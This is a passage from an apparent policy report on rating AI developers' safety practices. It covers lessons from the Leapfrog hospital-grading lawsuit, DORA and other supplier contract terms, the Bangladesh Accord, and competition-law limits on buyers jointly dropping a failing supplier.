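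The judge found the grades unfair because Leapfrog had used them to force hospitals into the survey. Leapfrog's own correspondence counted heavily against it. Binder had written that giving the lowest score would be a "major incentive to report to the survey". The expert panel never voted on the change, but one member, Patrick Romano, had advised that any penalty should be "clear and unmistakable". In another email, quoted in WPTV's *Judge rules Leapfrog Group used unfair tactics in grading hospitals*, Romano called the change "a simple business decision", because insurers and employers won't pay for data on too few hospitals.

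The trial left open whether the five hospitals were safe. Leapfrog's expert removed the four disputed measures, spread their weight over the rest, and found that the grades were still poor. The hospitals' expert gave the hospitals average marks on all seven missing measures and reached a different result. The judge found no conclusive answer and didn't think he needed one, because a grade can mislead people about its basis even if the grade is correct.

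The injunction stops Leapfrog from grading these hospitals with assumed values, from using different weights for hospitals that don't take part, and from lowering a grade because a hospital gave no data. Leapfrog also had to withdraw three rounds of grades and notify everyone who had paid to license them. It could not just leave out the missing measures, because a hospital that refuses the survey lacks seven measures of practice and Leapfrog's rules allow no more than six to be missing. The order covered only five hospitals, but in spring 2026 Leapfrog applied the change nationwide and listed about 450 hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned".

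### The appeal and the attorney general's suit

Binder (2026), in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare*, called the decision a threat to ratings of every kind, from Yelp's reviews to Moody's credit ratings. In September, Leapfrog told the appeals court that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Leapfrog also argued that even if the grades count as statements of fact, the hospitals had not proved malice, according to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*. In defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

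If the appeals court accepts the malice test, raters will be much safer, since an honest mistake in a method would rarely be reckless. But the argument fits Leapfrog's case awkwardly. A D grade is an opinion, but a score of 15 out of 100 for hand hygiene sounds more like a fact, and Leapfrog knew it had assigned that score for lack of information. Binder's warning about other ratings goes further than the ruling, which relied heavily on what Leapfrog had told readers about its data. Her concern is more justified on one point, since the judge let the rated companies sue in their own right. A rater can therefore face a consumer-protection case even if no consumer has complained.

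Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Leapfrog, and Binder personally, in November 2026 (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*). The complaint focuses on money. Leapfrog gets the largest share of its revenue from hospitals that pay $6,700 to $29,900 a year to advertise their grades, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*. Uthmeier alleges that Leapfrog changed its scoring when it faced a revenue shortfall of about $540,000, and that Binder asked for revenue to count towards her bonus. Leapfrog says its fees only cover the cost of the survey and grades. A rater of AI developers could avoid this suspicion by never selling them the right to advertise a good rating.

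Defending a rating in court is expensive, even for a rater that might win. The five hospitals have asked for $10.5 million in legal costs, which Leapfrog called a "financial death sentence" in a filing quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. The judge has postponed a decision on the costs until the appeals are over. The amount is more than the $7.2 million a year that inspecting six AI developers might cost, and those developers could afford a longer legal fight than five hospitals. Customers that set up a rating scheme should therefore budget for lawyers and insurance from the start.

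### Four responses to a developer's refusal

Some AI developers already refuse to cooperate with raters. Only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index answered its survey. When a developer turns down an inspection, the customers running a rating scheme have four main options.

| Response | Incentive to take part | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No grade | Weak | Lowest |
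| Grade from public data | Weak for a developer that looks better from outside than from inside | Moderate, and lower if the label states the basis |
| Published refusal | Fairly strong if customers act on it | Low, as long as the statement is accurate |
| Penalty in the score | Strongest | Highest |

Giving no grade is honest, but it lets the worst developers avoid a bad grade by refusing to take part. Leapfrog can leave out 450 hospitals and still compare more than 2,000. If two of six frontier developers dropped out, the scheme would lose a third of the field, possibly the third that customers most needed to know about. A missing grade can also look like a technicality, because Leapfrog also gives none to children's hospitals, which aren't suspected of hiding anything.

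Grading from public data works better for hospitals than it would for AI developers, because Medicare publishes infection rates even for hospitals that ignore Leapfrog. Public evidence about AI developers reveals much less about their internal controls. A company with a polished product and careless research controls would do best to refuse inspection and accept the public grade. The scheme could limit this incentive by publishing two results, one from inspection and one from public evidence, with the public result calculated the same way for every developer. Hwang and colleagues suggested something similar for hospitals, grading them all only on measures available for every hospital. This would also avoid the changing weights that the Florida injunction forbids.

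A published refusal would state what the inspectors asked for, when they asked, and what the developer answered. For example, it might say, "The company declined to provide its incident log and gave confidentiality as the reason." Under American law a true statement isn't defamatory, and this one is easy to prove with a letter. It also lets customers draw their own conclusions, which can put more pressure on a developer than expected.

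Suppose four developers would score 80, 70, 50 and 40 if inspected. If customers assume that any developer that refuses inspection is average, at 60, the two weaker ones will refuse. Customers who notice this will lower their estimate for refusers to 45. The developer that would score 50 then benefits from being inspected, and only the weakest still refuses. If customers reason this way, a rater doesn't need to invent a low score for refusers. The reasoning fails when developers have good reasons to refuse other than a low score, as small hospitals do. The largest AI developers could hardly claim a shortage of staff, but they can cite secrecy, so the scheme should offer ways to protect sensitive material before it records a refusal, and print the developer's reasons.

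Lowering a developer's score for refusing to take part puts the most pressure on it but makes the score less informative, because customers can't tell whether 15 out of 100 reflects terrible controls or a legal department that wouldn't cooperate. The rater could reduce the legal risk by labelling the penalty openly, as Romano advised, for example as "two grades lower for refusing inspection". RightShip's published rule for older ships without an inspection comes close to this. An open label would answer much of the complaint about deception. It might not answer the complaint about coercion, which Judge Middlebrooks treated as a separate wrong, and no court has yet ruled on such a label for an AI developer.

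The risk is somewhat lower when the readers are professionals, because a bank's purchasing department is more likely than a worried patient to read the method. But some risk remains. The judge counted insurers and employers among those Leapfrog's grades could harm, even though he called them more sophisticated.

When a developer refuses to take part, it is usually best to publish the refusal beside a separate grade for the product. Each customer can set its own consequence for refusing, but customers that want to agree on a common one also have to consider competition law. A customer can also strengthen its position by getting the developer's consent to inspection in advance. The Florida hospitals had never promised to answer Leapfrog's survey, but a developer that signs a contract with a right of inspection has promised to allow inspection, and the customer can enforce that promise without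 publishing a grade.

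## Contract terms that give a rating consequences

A developer can ignore a bad rating if none of its contracts mentions one. A customer can write a rating into a contract in two ways. The developer can promise to keep a certain grade, so that falling below it is a breach, or the parties can agree that a fall starts a fixed process of notices, repairs and restrictions, whether or not the developer has broken a promise. Either way, the customer also needs clauses that let it see evidence, learn of incidents and end the contract. EU law already requires banks to obtain many of these clauses, and shipowners' experience shows how a promise to keep a grade can go wrong.

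### What European banks must obtain from suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. Most of its duties fall on the financial firm. A supplier can refuse the contract terms it requires, but the firm then can't lawfully use that supplier for the work concerned.

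The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out these duties in Articles 28 to 30. Under Article 28, the firm must check a supplier before signing, and its contract must allow it to terminate in four situations:

- The supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract.
- The firm's monitoring turns up circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance.
- There is evidence of weaknesses in the supplier's overall management of technology risk.
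- The contract prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively.

Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop the firm from monitoring the service. Article 30 requires every contract to cover where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back, and the supplier's help after an incident, at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand.

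The list is longer if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm. The supplier must then report developments that could harm the service and take part in security tests that imitate real attackers. It must also grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the firm or to a third party the firm appoints. If the contract ends, the supplier must keep providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere.

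A shared inspector could be that third party, so DORA gives banks a good start on a rating scheme. But the access is for monitoring the supplier's performance, and a developer could argue that its unreleased research models are unrelated to the service. The parties can also agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A bank that uses a model only to summarise meeting notes probably gets no right of inspection.

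The termination ground in DORA closest to a developer rating is weak management of technology risk. A bank could plausibly cite July's break-ins, which reached OpenAI's own research systems, as evidence of it. The bank would find it much harder to use this ground because a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since DORA covers the security and continuity of financial services.

Supervisors can directly fine a supplier they have designated as critical to the financial sector if it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection. The fine can be up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum total would be about €50 million. The fines enforce access and reporting, and supervisors can't impose them merely because a supplier rejects their recommendations.

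Suppliers have mostly responded to DORA with paperwork. Microsoft publishes a document that maps its contracts to Article 30 and the related subcontracting rules. DeepL's *DORA Addendum* explains that the translation company spreads the required terms across its main agreement, its data agreement and a special addendum. The general terms of OpenAI and Anthropic offer much less than Article 30 requires for a critical function, so a bank wanting to use their models for one would have to negotiate a supplement.

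The requests are likely to get tougher. On 31 July 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a statement on the cyber risks of frontier AI. The law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), written for technology suppliers, says the statement creates no new legal duties for them. Goodwin still expects financial customers to ask how suppliers govern model development, how their models fail, and which subcontractors they depend on. It also advises suppliers to hold customers to the proportionality principle, under which a small or low-risk firm needs less. Developers will probably use that argument to resist inspections.

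### When a ship's rating changes during a contract

A time charter is a contract to hire a ship and its crew for a period. Some charterers wanted owners to promise that a ship would stay approved by RightShip throughout the charter. BIMCO's *Dry Bulk Marine Risk Assessment Clause for Time Charter Parties 2013* (2013) explains why this promise was bad for owners. RightShip assessed a ship's suitability just before a particular job, so no owner could obtain approval for a whole charter. The rating could also change at short notice for outside reasons the owner didn't yet know about. A charterer that had found a cheaper ship could then use the change as an excuse to terminate the contract.

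BIMCO, a shipping association, wrote a standard clause to replace such promises. The charterer may assess the ship from documents at any time and at its own expense, but the owner doesn't promise a good result. The owner supplies the non-confidential documents it has on hand. The charterer can send an inspector only if the assessment has given it specific grounds, it provides a checklist in advance, and the owner approves. The owner can't unreasonably withhold approval, and the charterer pays for any delay or damage the visit causes.

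The owner receives a copy of the assessment and has to make a diligent effort to follow its recommendations, but only those that stay within the owner's existing duties under the charter and the rules of the bodies that certify and register the ship. The assessment doesn't give the charterer a right to stop paying hire. The charterer keeps its other rights, so it can still act if the inspector finds a fault that breaches another term of the charter.

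This clause would be too weak for AI. Detailed rules govern ships, so an owner's existing duties already cover most of what a sensible inspector would recommend. An AI developer has far fewer outside rules to obey, so a promise to follow recommendations only within its existing duties might commit it to almost nothing. An exemption for confidential papers would also let the developer withhold its incident log and internal risk reports, the documents a rater most needs. The clause's procedural safeguards are worth copying, especially the supplier's right to see the assessment and its protection against changes it didn't cause.

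### Information and audit rights

An audit clause requires the developer to hand over certain documents and let an inspector in. If the clause lists the documents and sets deadlines, the customer can prove a breach by showing a dated request that the developer didn't answer in time. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" is much harder to enforce.

Suppliers usually narrow this audit clause by offering a report instead of access. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised customers a copy of its latest independent security audit, at most once a year. A data processing addendum from OpenAI (2025), in force since January 2026, does allow inspections where data protection law requires them. The customer pays, can inspect only once a year, and may check only how OpenAI handles personal data. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. The November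 2026 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contains no audit right of its own, although Anthropic makes SOC 2 reports available through an online compliance centre. None of these terms would give an inspector access to a register of internal models.

Confidentiality clauses also limit what customers can share with each other for a joint rating. Both companies let a customer pass on confidential information only to people such as its staff and agents who need to know it. A bank could therefore show OpenAI's audit report to a consultant but not to the other members of a rating scheme. The banks that jointly audit cloud providers solved this by having the provider waive its confidentiality agreements.

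Customers may need permission even to test the product. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids them to bypass the service's safety mitigations. Read literally, this ban covers the attacks a red team would try. A customer should ask for express permission to run such tests and to share the results with the rater.

### Notice of incidents and model changes

An incident clause requires the developer to report certain events within a fixed time. To prove that a report was late, the customer must compare the date of the notice with the date the developer's staff first recorded the problem. The clause therefore works properly only if the customer also has the right to see the incident log.

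Developers narrow the clause mainly by how they define an incident. OpenAI's addendum promises notice "without undue delay" after it learns of a breach of personal data. By OpenAI's account, the July break-in at Hugging Face affected no customer data, so this promise would not have obliged OpenAI to tell its customers about it. A rating clause should also cover serious failures in internal research systems.

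The contract should also define "aware", because a warning can stall inside a company, as the one about OpenAI's message board did. If a company counts as aware only when its senior managers know, poor internal communication gives it more time to report. The reporting period should start when anyone responsible for monitoring or security records the event.

The customer needs notice before the developer replaces a model or alters its safety settings, and enough time to retest its own systems while the old version is still available. The customer can prove an unannounced change with the version numbers in its logs. Developers will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, which the customer could accept if the developer explains each fix afterwards.

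OpenAI's standard promise is much narrower. The company notifies customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and a customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found this five-day window still in place in August 2026. A new model that was more capable but less well controlled wouldn't trigger the notice. The 2025 agreement also let a customer leave if OpenAI materially weakened its security measures, but only within five business days of the update, so a customer that noticed the change later could not use this right.

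### Minimum ratings and time for repairs

A contract that requires a minimum rating can put a developer in breach when it has done nothing wrong, because the rating can fall when the rater changes its method. In the earlier example, imaginary Developer A dropped from 60 to 54 when the rater gave more weight to internal models. If A had promised to stay above 55, the new weighting would have put it in breach. Even so, a minimum rating looks like the easiest term to enforce, because the customer only has to point to the published rating.

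Developers will therefore want to promise cooperation rather than a particular grade, as shipowners do under BIMCO's clause. A fair compromise is for the contract to name the rater and the version of its method. When the method changes, the rater calculates the score under both versions for a year, and only a fall under the old version has consequences. The developer can contest factual errors, and an expired inspection counts against the developer only if the developer caused the delay.

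A contract can require a specific practice instead of a grade. If the customer cares most about whether monitoring covers every internal agent, the developer can promise that it does, and an inspector's finding that it doesn't becomes evidence of a breach. For anything the rater treats as a gate, promising the practice is usually better than promising a grade. The overall grade is more useful for deciding how closely to watch a developer or whether to give it new work.

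A correction period obliges the developer to fix a fault by a deadline. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms both allow 30 days to fix a material breach, after which the other side can terminate the contract. This helps a customer only if the fault is a breach, and poor control of internal models generally wouldn't be one under those terms.

A single deadline also doesn't work for every fault. Thirty days is plenty of time to supply a missing document, too long to leave an unmonitored agent with access to sensitive systems, and too short to rebuild the security around model weights. The contract could require the developer to contain any immediate danger within days and then complete repairs on a timetable the inspector considers realistic.

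Suppliers often try to promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to repair a fault, which makes a breach hard to prove. The customer should insist that a fault counts as open until the inspector has tested the repair.

### Suspension and termination

The developers' published terms give the right to suspend service mostly to the developer. Anthropic, for example, can suspend service if a customer breaks the usage policy or if providing the service would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed suspension for legal reasons, breaches and security emergencies.

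A customer can usually suspend a service by not using it, but may still have to pay. OpenAI's minimum spending commitments are generally non-cancellable. Suppose a bank commits to spending £12 million in a year and stops using the service after four months, having spent £4 million. OpenAI still collects the other £8 million, so the suspension costs OpenAI nothing until renewal. A useful suspension clause reduces the commitment in proportion to the uses that the customer has stopped. The customer should be able to invoke the clause on the inspector's finding alone, without proving that it has already suffered a loss. Developers will probably ask to limit the suspension to the affected product and to end it as soon as the repair passes inspection.

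A customer on Anthropic's standard terms can terminate at any time by giving notice, so it doesn't need a bad rating as a reason. But it might give up some of that freedom if it negotiates a discount in return for a spending commitment. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, any unpaid commitment fell due immediately unless the customer terminated for cause. A contract with a spending commitment should therefore state that termination after the developer fails to repair a problem counts as termination for cause.

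Customers can't rely on damages as a substitute for these terms, because both developers usually limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, so a bank that has to switch quickly must cover that cost itself.

Disputes are also slow. The customer must first try to settle informally, for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 with OpenAI, and then go to arbitration. If findings about monitoring expire after about three months, a rating could be out of date before an arbitrator looks at it. An independent expert could decide more quickly whether the rater applied its method correctly, with restrictions staying in force in the meantime.

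The bank also needs time to switch. Both developers' standard terms end access on termination, whereas DORA requires a transition period for critical functions and an exit plan that the firm has tested. Any customer that depends on a model should want both, because the developer has little reason to take the right to terminate seriously if the customer has no alternative.

### Online terms and negotiated terms

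A customer can lose the good terms it negotiated if another document overrides them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, prevail over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, and make the customer responsible for supervising its agents. Anthropic can change its general terms on 30 days' notice. A negotiated rating clause should say that it overrides all online terms, including later versions.

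Governments have obtained some protection of this kind. In a 2024 agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI accepted that material changes to its policies would apply only if the customer agreed to them.

Small buyers have less success in setting contract terms. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Many of the cities borrowed language from a model addendum written by a coalition of local governments, which requires suppliers to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and let the city monitor and audit performance. But when a purchase was cheap enough to skip the formal process, the city accepted the supplier's terms unchanged. Cities that joined another government's existing contract often didn't renegotiate it. After a system had caused harm,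 several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

Seven cities can't represent all public buyers, and the interviews ended in mid-2024. The regrets still support agreeing on the consequences of a rating before signing, because the supplier has little reason to offer better terms once staff depend on its system.

### Passing duties on to subcontractors

Many customers never deal with a frontier developer, because they buy an agent that a software company built on the developer's model. A subcontractor clause requires the software company to get the same promises from the developer that it makes to the customer. The customer can prove a breach by asking for the relevant part of the software company's contract with the developer, or by trying to use a right that the clause should have secured.

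Suppliers narrow the clause by limiting which subcontractors it covers and how closely the duties must match. OpenAI's addendum covers only subcontractors that process personal data, and requires them to accept duties "comparable" to OpenAI's own. A customer has 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the customer and OpenAI can't find a solution, either can end the affected services, and the customer gets back prepaid fees for the remaining period. OpenAI stays liable for what these subcontractors do. This is a sensible model for a rating clause, but a rating clause would also have to run the other way, from the software company up to the developer.

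A small software company may promise an inspection that it can't arrange without the AI developer's consent, so the customer should ask to see that consent before relying on the promise.

### Buying through a cloud provider

Large companies often buy a developer's models through the cloud provider that already runs their computers. This saves them from vetting another supplier, but it can leave them without a contract with the developer. If the cloud provider sells the model entirely on its own terms, a bank can make demands only of the cloud provider, which can give the bank only the access that its own contract with the developer secures. Microsoft's DORA document, for example, sets out what Microsoft has promised, but it can't by itself give an inspector access to OpenAI's research department.

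Some cloud purchases work differently. In March 2024, Anthropic had its own terms for customers that used its Claude models through Google Cloud (Anthropic, 2024). It also has terms for US government agencies that buy through a reseller, with its data addendum attached to the reseller's order. Google both develops models and sells cloud services, so a bank that buys Gemini and Claude through Google Cloud is dealing with the developer only for Gemini. The bank therefore has to check its contracts for each model.

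The cloud provider also collects the customer's payment and may not share it with the developer. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in April 2026, Microsoft stops sharing its AI revenue with OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). So if a bank stops using OpenAI's models through Microsoft, Microsoft loses the sale, but OpenAI may lose very little directly. Microsoft could press OpenAI on its customers' behalf, but it has a strong reason to stay on good terms because OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services.

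When a customer buys a developer's models through a cloud provider, the simplest remedy is a short side agreement in which the developer gives the customer the right to information, incident notices and inspection. The customer keeps paying the cloud provider, under a contract that lets the customer suspend or drop that developer's models without losing its discount on everything else. If the developer won't sign, the cloud provider could obtain those rights itself and share the inspector's report with the customer. If neither arrangement is possible, the customer should rate the developer on public evidence and limit what it uses the models for.

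### What happens when a developer's rating falls

Suppose a bank has a year left on a contract that commits it to spend £1 million a month with a developer. Of this, £500,000 pays for agents, including £250,000 for agents that can move money. An inspector then finds that several of the developer's internal agents run without monitoring, and the developer's rating drops from B to D. The consequences under the contract could take effect in steps.

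| Time | What the developer must do | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Contain any immediate danger within three working days | Stop adding new uses |
| Day 14 | Contest any factual errors, or show that a change of method caused the fall | Keep the freeze while an independent expert decides within ten days |
| Day 30 | Deliver a repair plan with dates and a named executive | If there is no adequate plan, suspend the agents that move money and cut the commitment by £250,000 a month |
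| Day 90 | Let the inspector test the repairs | If they fail, suspend all agents and cut the commitment by £500,000 a month |
| Day 180 | Let the inspector test again | If the repairs still fail, terminate for cause, owe none of the remaining commitment, and keep access for up to a year while moving |

A developer that did nothing would lose £500,000 between days 30 and 90 and another £1.5 million by day 180. It would then lose the remaining £6 million of the commitment, minus whatever the bank spent while moving. A developer that repaired the fault within 30 days would lose only some new business, and the restrictions would end once the inspector confirmed the repair.

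The bank could skip to suspension if the finding put its own customers in immediate danger. If the developer refused a return visit, the bank would move to the next step as though the repairs had failed. This pressures the developer without a Leapfrog-style penalty in the published score.

Suspension also hurts the bank, which has to do the agents' work some other way. It should test substitutes in advance, starting with those for the agents that move money. Even if the bank has a substitute ready, £2 million over six months is a small loss for a company that earns billions, and the developer may decide that the repair costs more than this one customer is worth.

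## Agreeing to drop a supplier that fails, and the limits set by competition law

If one bank suspends a developer's agents, the developer may lose £2 million, which is too little to justify a £60 million repair. If 50 such banks suspended them together, the developer would lose £100 million, more than the repair would cost. Oil companies don't threaten tanker operators jointly, because SIRE sets no pass mark and each company decides alone. Clothing brands did threaten factories jointly in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse of 2013. Their agreement is a good model for a joint refusal to buy, but competition law may stop AI customers from copying all of it.

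### Why buyers abandon a joint threat

In this example, the threat works only if at least 31 of the 50 banks carry it out. Suppose suspending the agents costs each bank £300,000, because staff have to do the agents' work. A bank that expects 40 others to act can keep its agents, save the £300,000 and still benefit from the repair. A bank that expects only ten others to act will also keep its agents, since suspending them would achieve nothing. If 25 banks keep their agents for either reason, the developer loses £50 million and is better off leaving the fault alone.

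A penalty for dropping out would solve both problems. If a bank that kept buying owed the group £500,000, suspending purchases would be cheaper for it whatever the others did, and the developer could work this out in advance. But someone has to collect the penalty, and banks that may later want leniency have little reason to pursue each other. Someone outside the group also has to decide when the developer has failed, or the members will argue about whether the fault is serious enough. And the developer has to believe that it will keep the business if it fixes the fault.

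### How the Accord bound the brands

Before the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, many large clothing buyers checked their Bangladeshi suppliers through their own programmes, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Auditors had examined at least two of the building's factories against a code of conduct shared by European retailers, but they hadn't assessed whether the building was structurally sound. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered the workers back in, and 1,134 people died.

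More thorough audits might not have been enough. A brand that bought a tenth of a factory's output could find a dangerous wall and still fail to get it rebuilt, because the owner would keep the other nine-tenths of the orders even if the brand left.

Within weeks, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement. Early signatories included H&M, Tesco and Benetton (Alford, 2013, *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*). The initial members were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015 there were 220 brands.

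A committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports except in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each, so no factory chose or paid its own inspector. A brand could submit its own inspections if they were good enough, but the Accord's team still had to visit each factory at least once.

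The factory and its customers received the inspector's report within two weeks, and the public could read it at most a few weeks later. The inspector also named factories that were slow to make repairs. The Accord published a list of all the suppliers but kept secret which brand bought from which factory.

Every brand had to make its suppliers complete the repairs on a fixed timetable. If a factory refused to cooperate, each brand that bought from it had to give notice, then a warning, and finally end the relationship. The factory could therefore lose all its Accord customers. The brands also promised to keep orders from their main suppliers at or above the previous year's level for two years, as long as the business was viable and the factory met the requirements.

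The arbitration clause bound the brands and unions, not the factories. A union that thought a brand was breaking its promises could take the dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then to arbitrators. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' ruling. The unions became the missing enforcer, because their members worked in the buildings and they had no supply contracts to protect. They brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went to repairs at its suppliers.

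A binding agreement among AI customers would need a party to fill the unions' role. A non-profit representing people an AI incident could harm might be suitable, if the agreement gave it the right to bring a case and a fund to pay for one.

Boudreau notes that several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. The Alliance could still suspend a factory from every member's supply base, but it did not have unions as enforcers.

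### Factories covered, suppliers dropped and the cost of repairs

By its own count, the Accord had inspected more than 1,600 factories by 2018, and they had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections. These factories employed more than two million people. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers and suspended 179 suppliers while it operated. Together, the two schemes oversaw 60 to 70 percent of the sector. The government was responsible for the rest, with help from the International Labour Organization.

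The 179 suspensions show that the buyers were willing to act, but not how many workers became safer, since a suspended factory could keep operating with the same wiring and sell to somebody else. A joint refusal by AI customers would have a similar limit, because a developer that lost them could still use its models internally.

Much of the criticism was about money. The brands' capped contributions paid for inspections and training, but not for repairs such as fire doors or stronger columns. The Accord required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable, and suggested loans, joint investments or direct payment, but let each brand choose its method. Factory owners complained that they paid for most of the work while brands kept pressing for low prices. The brands also had to require factories to keep paying workers their regular wages for up to six months during repairs, which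 would have been hardest on small firms.

Suppliers with enough at stake will challenge the scheme itself, as the Florida hospitals did when they sued Leapfrog. In Bangladesh, a factory that had lost its Accord customers went to court, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating in the country. The Accord won more time, and in 2020 its work passed to a new body that gives factory owners seats alongside brands and unions.

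### Boudreau's experiment with the Alliance

The economist Laura Boudreau tested whether enforcement by a group of buyers improves safety. A 2013 law in Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government hardly enforced it. The 29 Alliance buyers had committed to enforcing it themselves, and Boudreau arranged for them to do so in a random order.

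The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in 2017 and 2018. The Alliance started its programme at 41 of them during the study and at the other 43 afterwards. At each factory, it trained four committee members for two days, approved an action plan, and monitored the committee closely for six months. The factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each required activity, and repeated failures moved it towards suspension by all 29 buyers.

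About five months after the first visit, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher at the factories in the programme than at the others. Committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Recorded injuries, mainly minor ones, rose slightly, probably because workers reported more of them. Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for the changes, or that productivity fell.

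Four or five months later, the gain in compliance had lasted. The safety index was still higher, but chance could explain the difference. The gains in compliance and safety were much larger at well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

These effects are modest and concern one rule. All 84 factories could already lose their Alliance customers for ignoring its other programmes, so the experiment measured the value of closer monitoring under an existing joint threat. It doesn't show how the factories would have behaved without that threat, or whether committees prevent deaths, since there were none in either group. Boudreau cites more direct evidence on the threat from a study of Gap's suppliers, where a failing audit grade improved compliance when it could lead to fewer orders.

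The difference between well and badly managed factories may be the most useful result for AI customers. A developer that doesn't know which internal agents are running can't monitor them, even if its customers insist, so the repair plan may need to start with better management.

### American cases on private standards

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, can come under either approach. AI customers have to take this law seriously because banks compete with other banks and retailers with other retailers.

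In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a trade association twice refused to approve a company's gas burner. The rejection was so damaging because gas utilities in the association acted on it together, refusing to supply gas for the burner. The company alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that rival manufacturers had influenced them. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it and held that such a joint refusal could be illegal even if the victim was one small firm whose failure would barely affect the market.

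The Court was more lenient in Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without giving a reason or a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. To prove that it was, the member would have had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete. Competition law therefore doesn't always require a right of appeal, though having one helps show that a group acted on the merits.

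In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code, a standard that many governments adopt as law. The steel makers argued that they were only trying to influence those governments, but the Court rejected this defence. It also recognised that safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures for setting them prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

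A good motive doesn't justify an agreement that restricts competition, either. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. AI customers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by giving buyers reliable information. They couldn't just argue that safer AI was worth a loss of competition.

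These cases make it risky to let developers help write the requirements, as Observer proposed in October. Developers know their models best and should give evidence. But if OpenAI and Google voted for a requirement that a smaller rival couldn't afford, the rival could compare them to the steel makers. The legal problem is also harder in AI because there are fewer suppliers. Dropping one garment factory among thousands barely affects competition between factories, while dropping one of six frontier developers could leave every buyer with noticeably less choice.

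### The European guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors) are more encouraging. They say that companies can generally share a database of which suppliers have sustainable practices, as long as it neither requires nor forbids anyone to buy from them. This closely resembles customers sharing an inspection but deciding separately whether to buy.

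The guidelines also describe conditions under which a common sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law. The process of setting the standard must be transparent and open to interested competitors, and nobody may force outsiders to join. Members can bind themselves to the standard but must be free to go further. They may not exchange sensitive commercial information that the standard doesn't need. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined share of each affected market must be no more than 20 percent. A standard that doesn't meet these conditions may still be legal, but it must be assessed individually.

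The guidelines' examples of sustainability include human rights and animal welfare but not AI safety, so customers would need legal advice before relying on this part. The market-share condition is also awkward for a joint refusal, because a larger group has more influence over the developer but a weaker claim to protection.

### The advertising cases

Recent American cases about advertising most closely resemble what AI customers might try. Advertisers don't want their ads next to offensive or illegal material, so advertising agencies compete to offer them "brand safety" standards. In April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of agreeing with their main rivals on a common minimum standard. The FTC objected especially to the standard's inclusion of "misinformation", which it said cut off advertising money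 from disfavoured political views.

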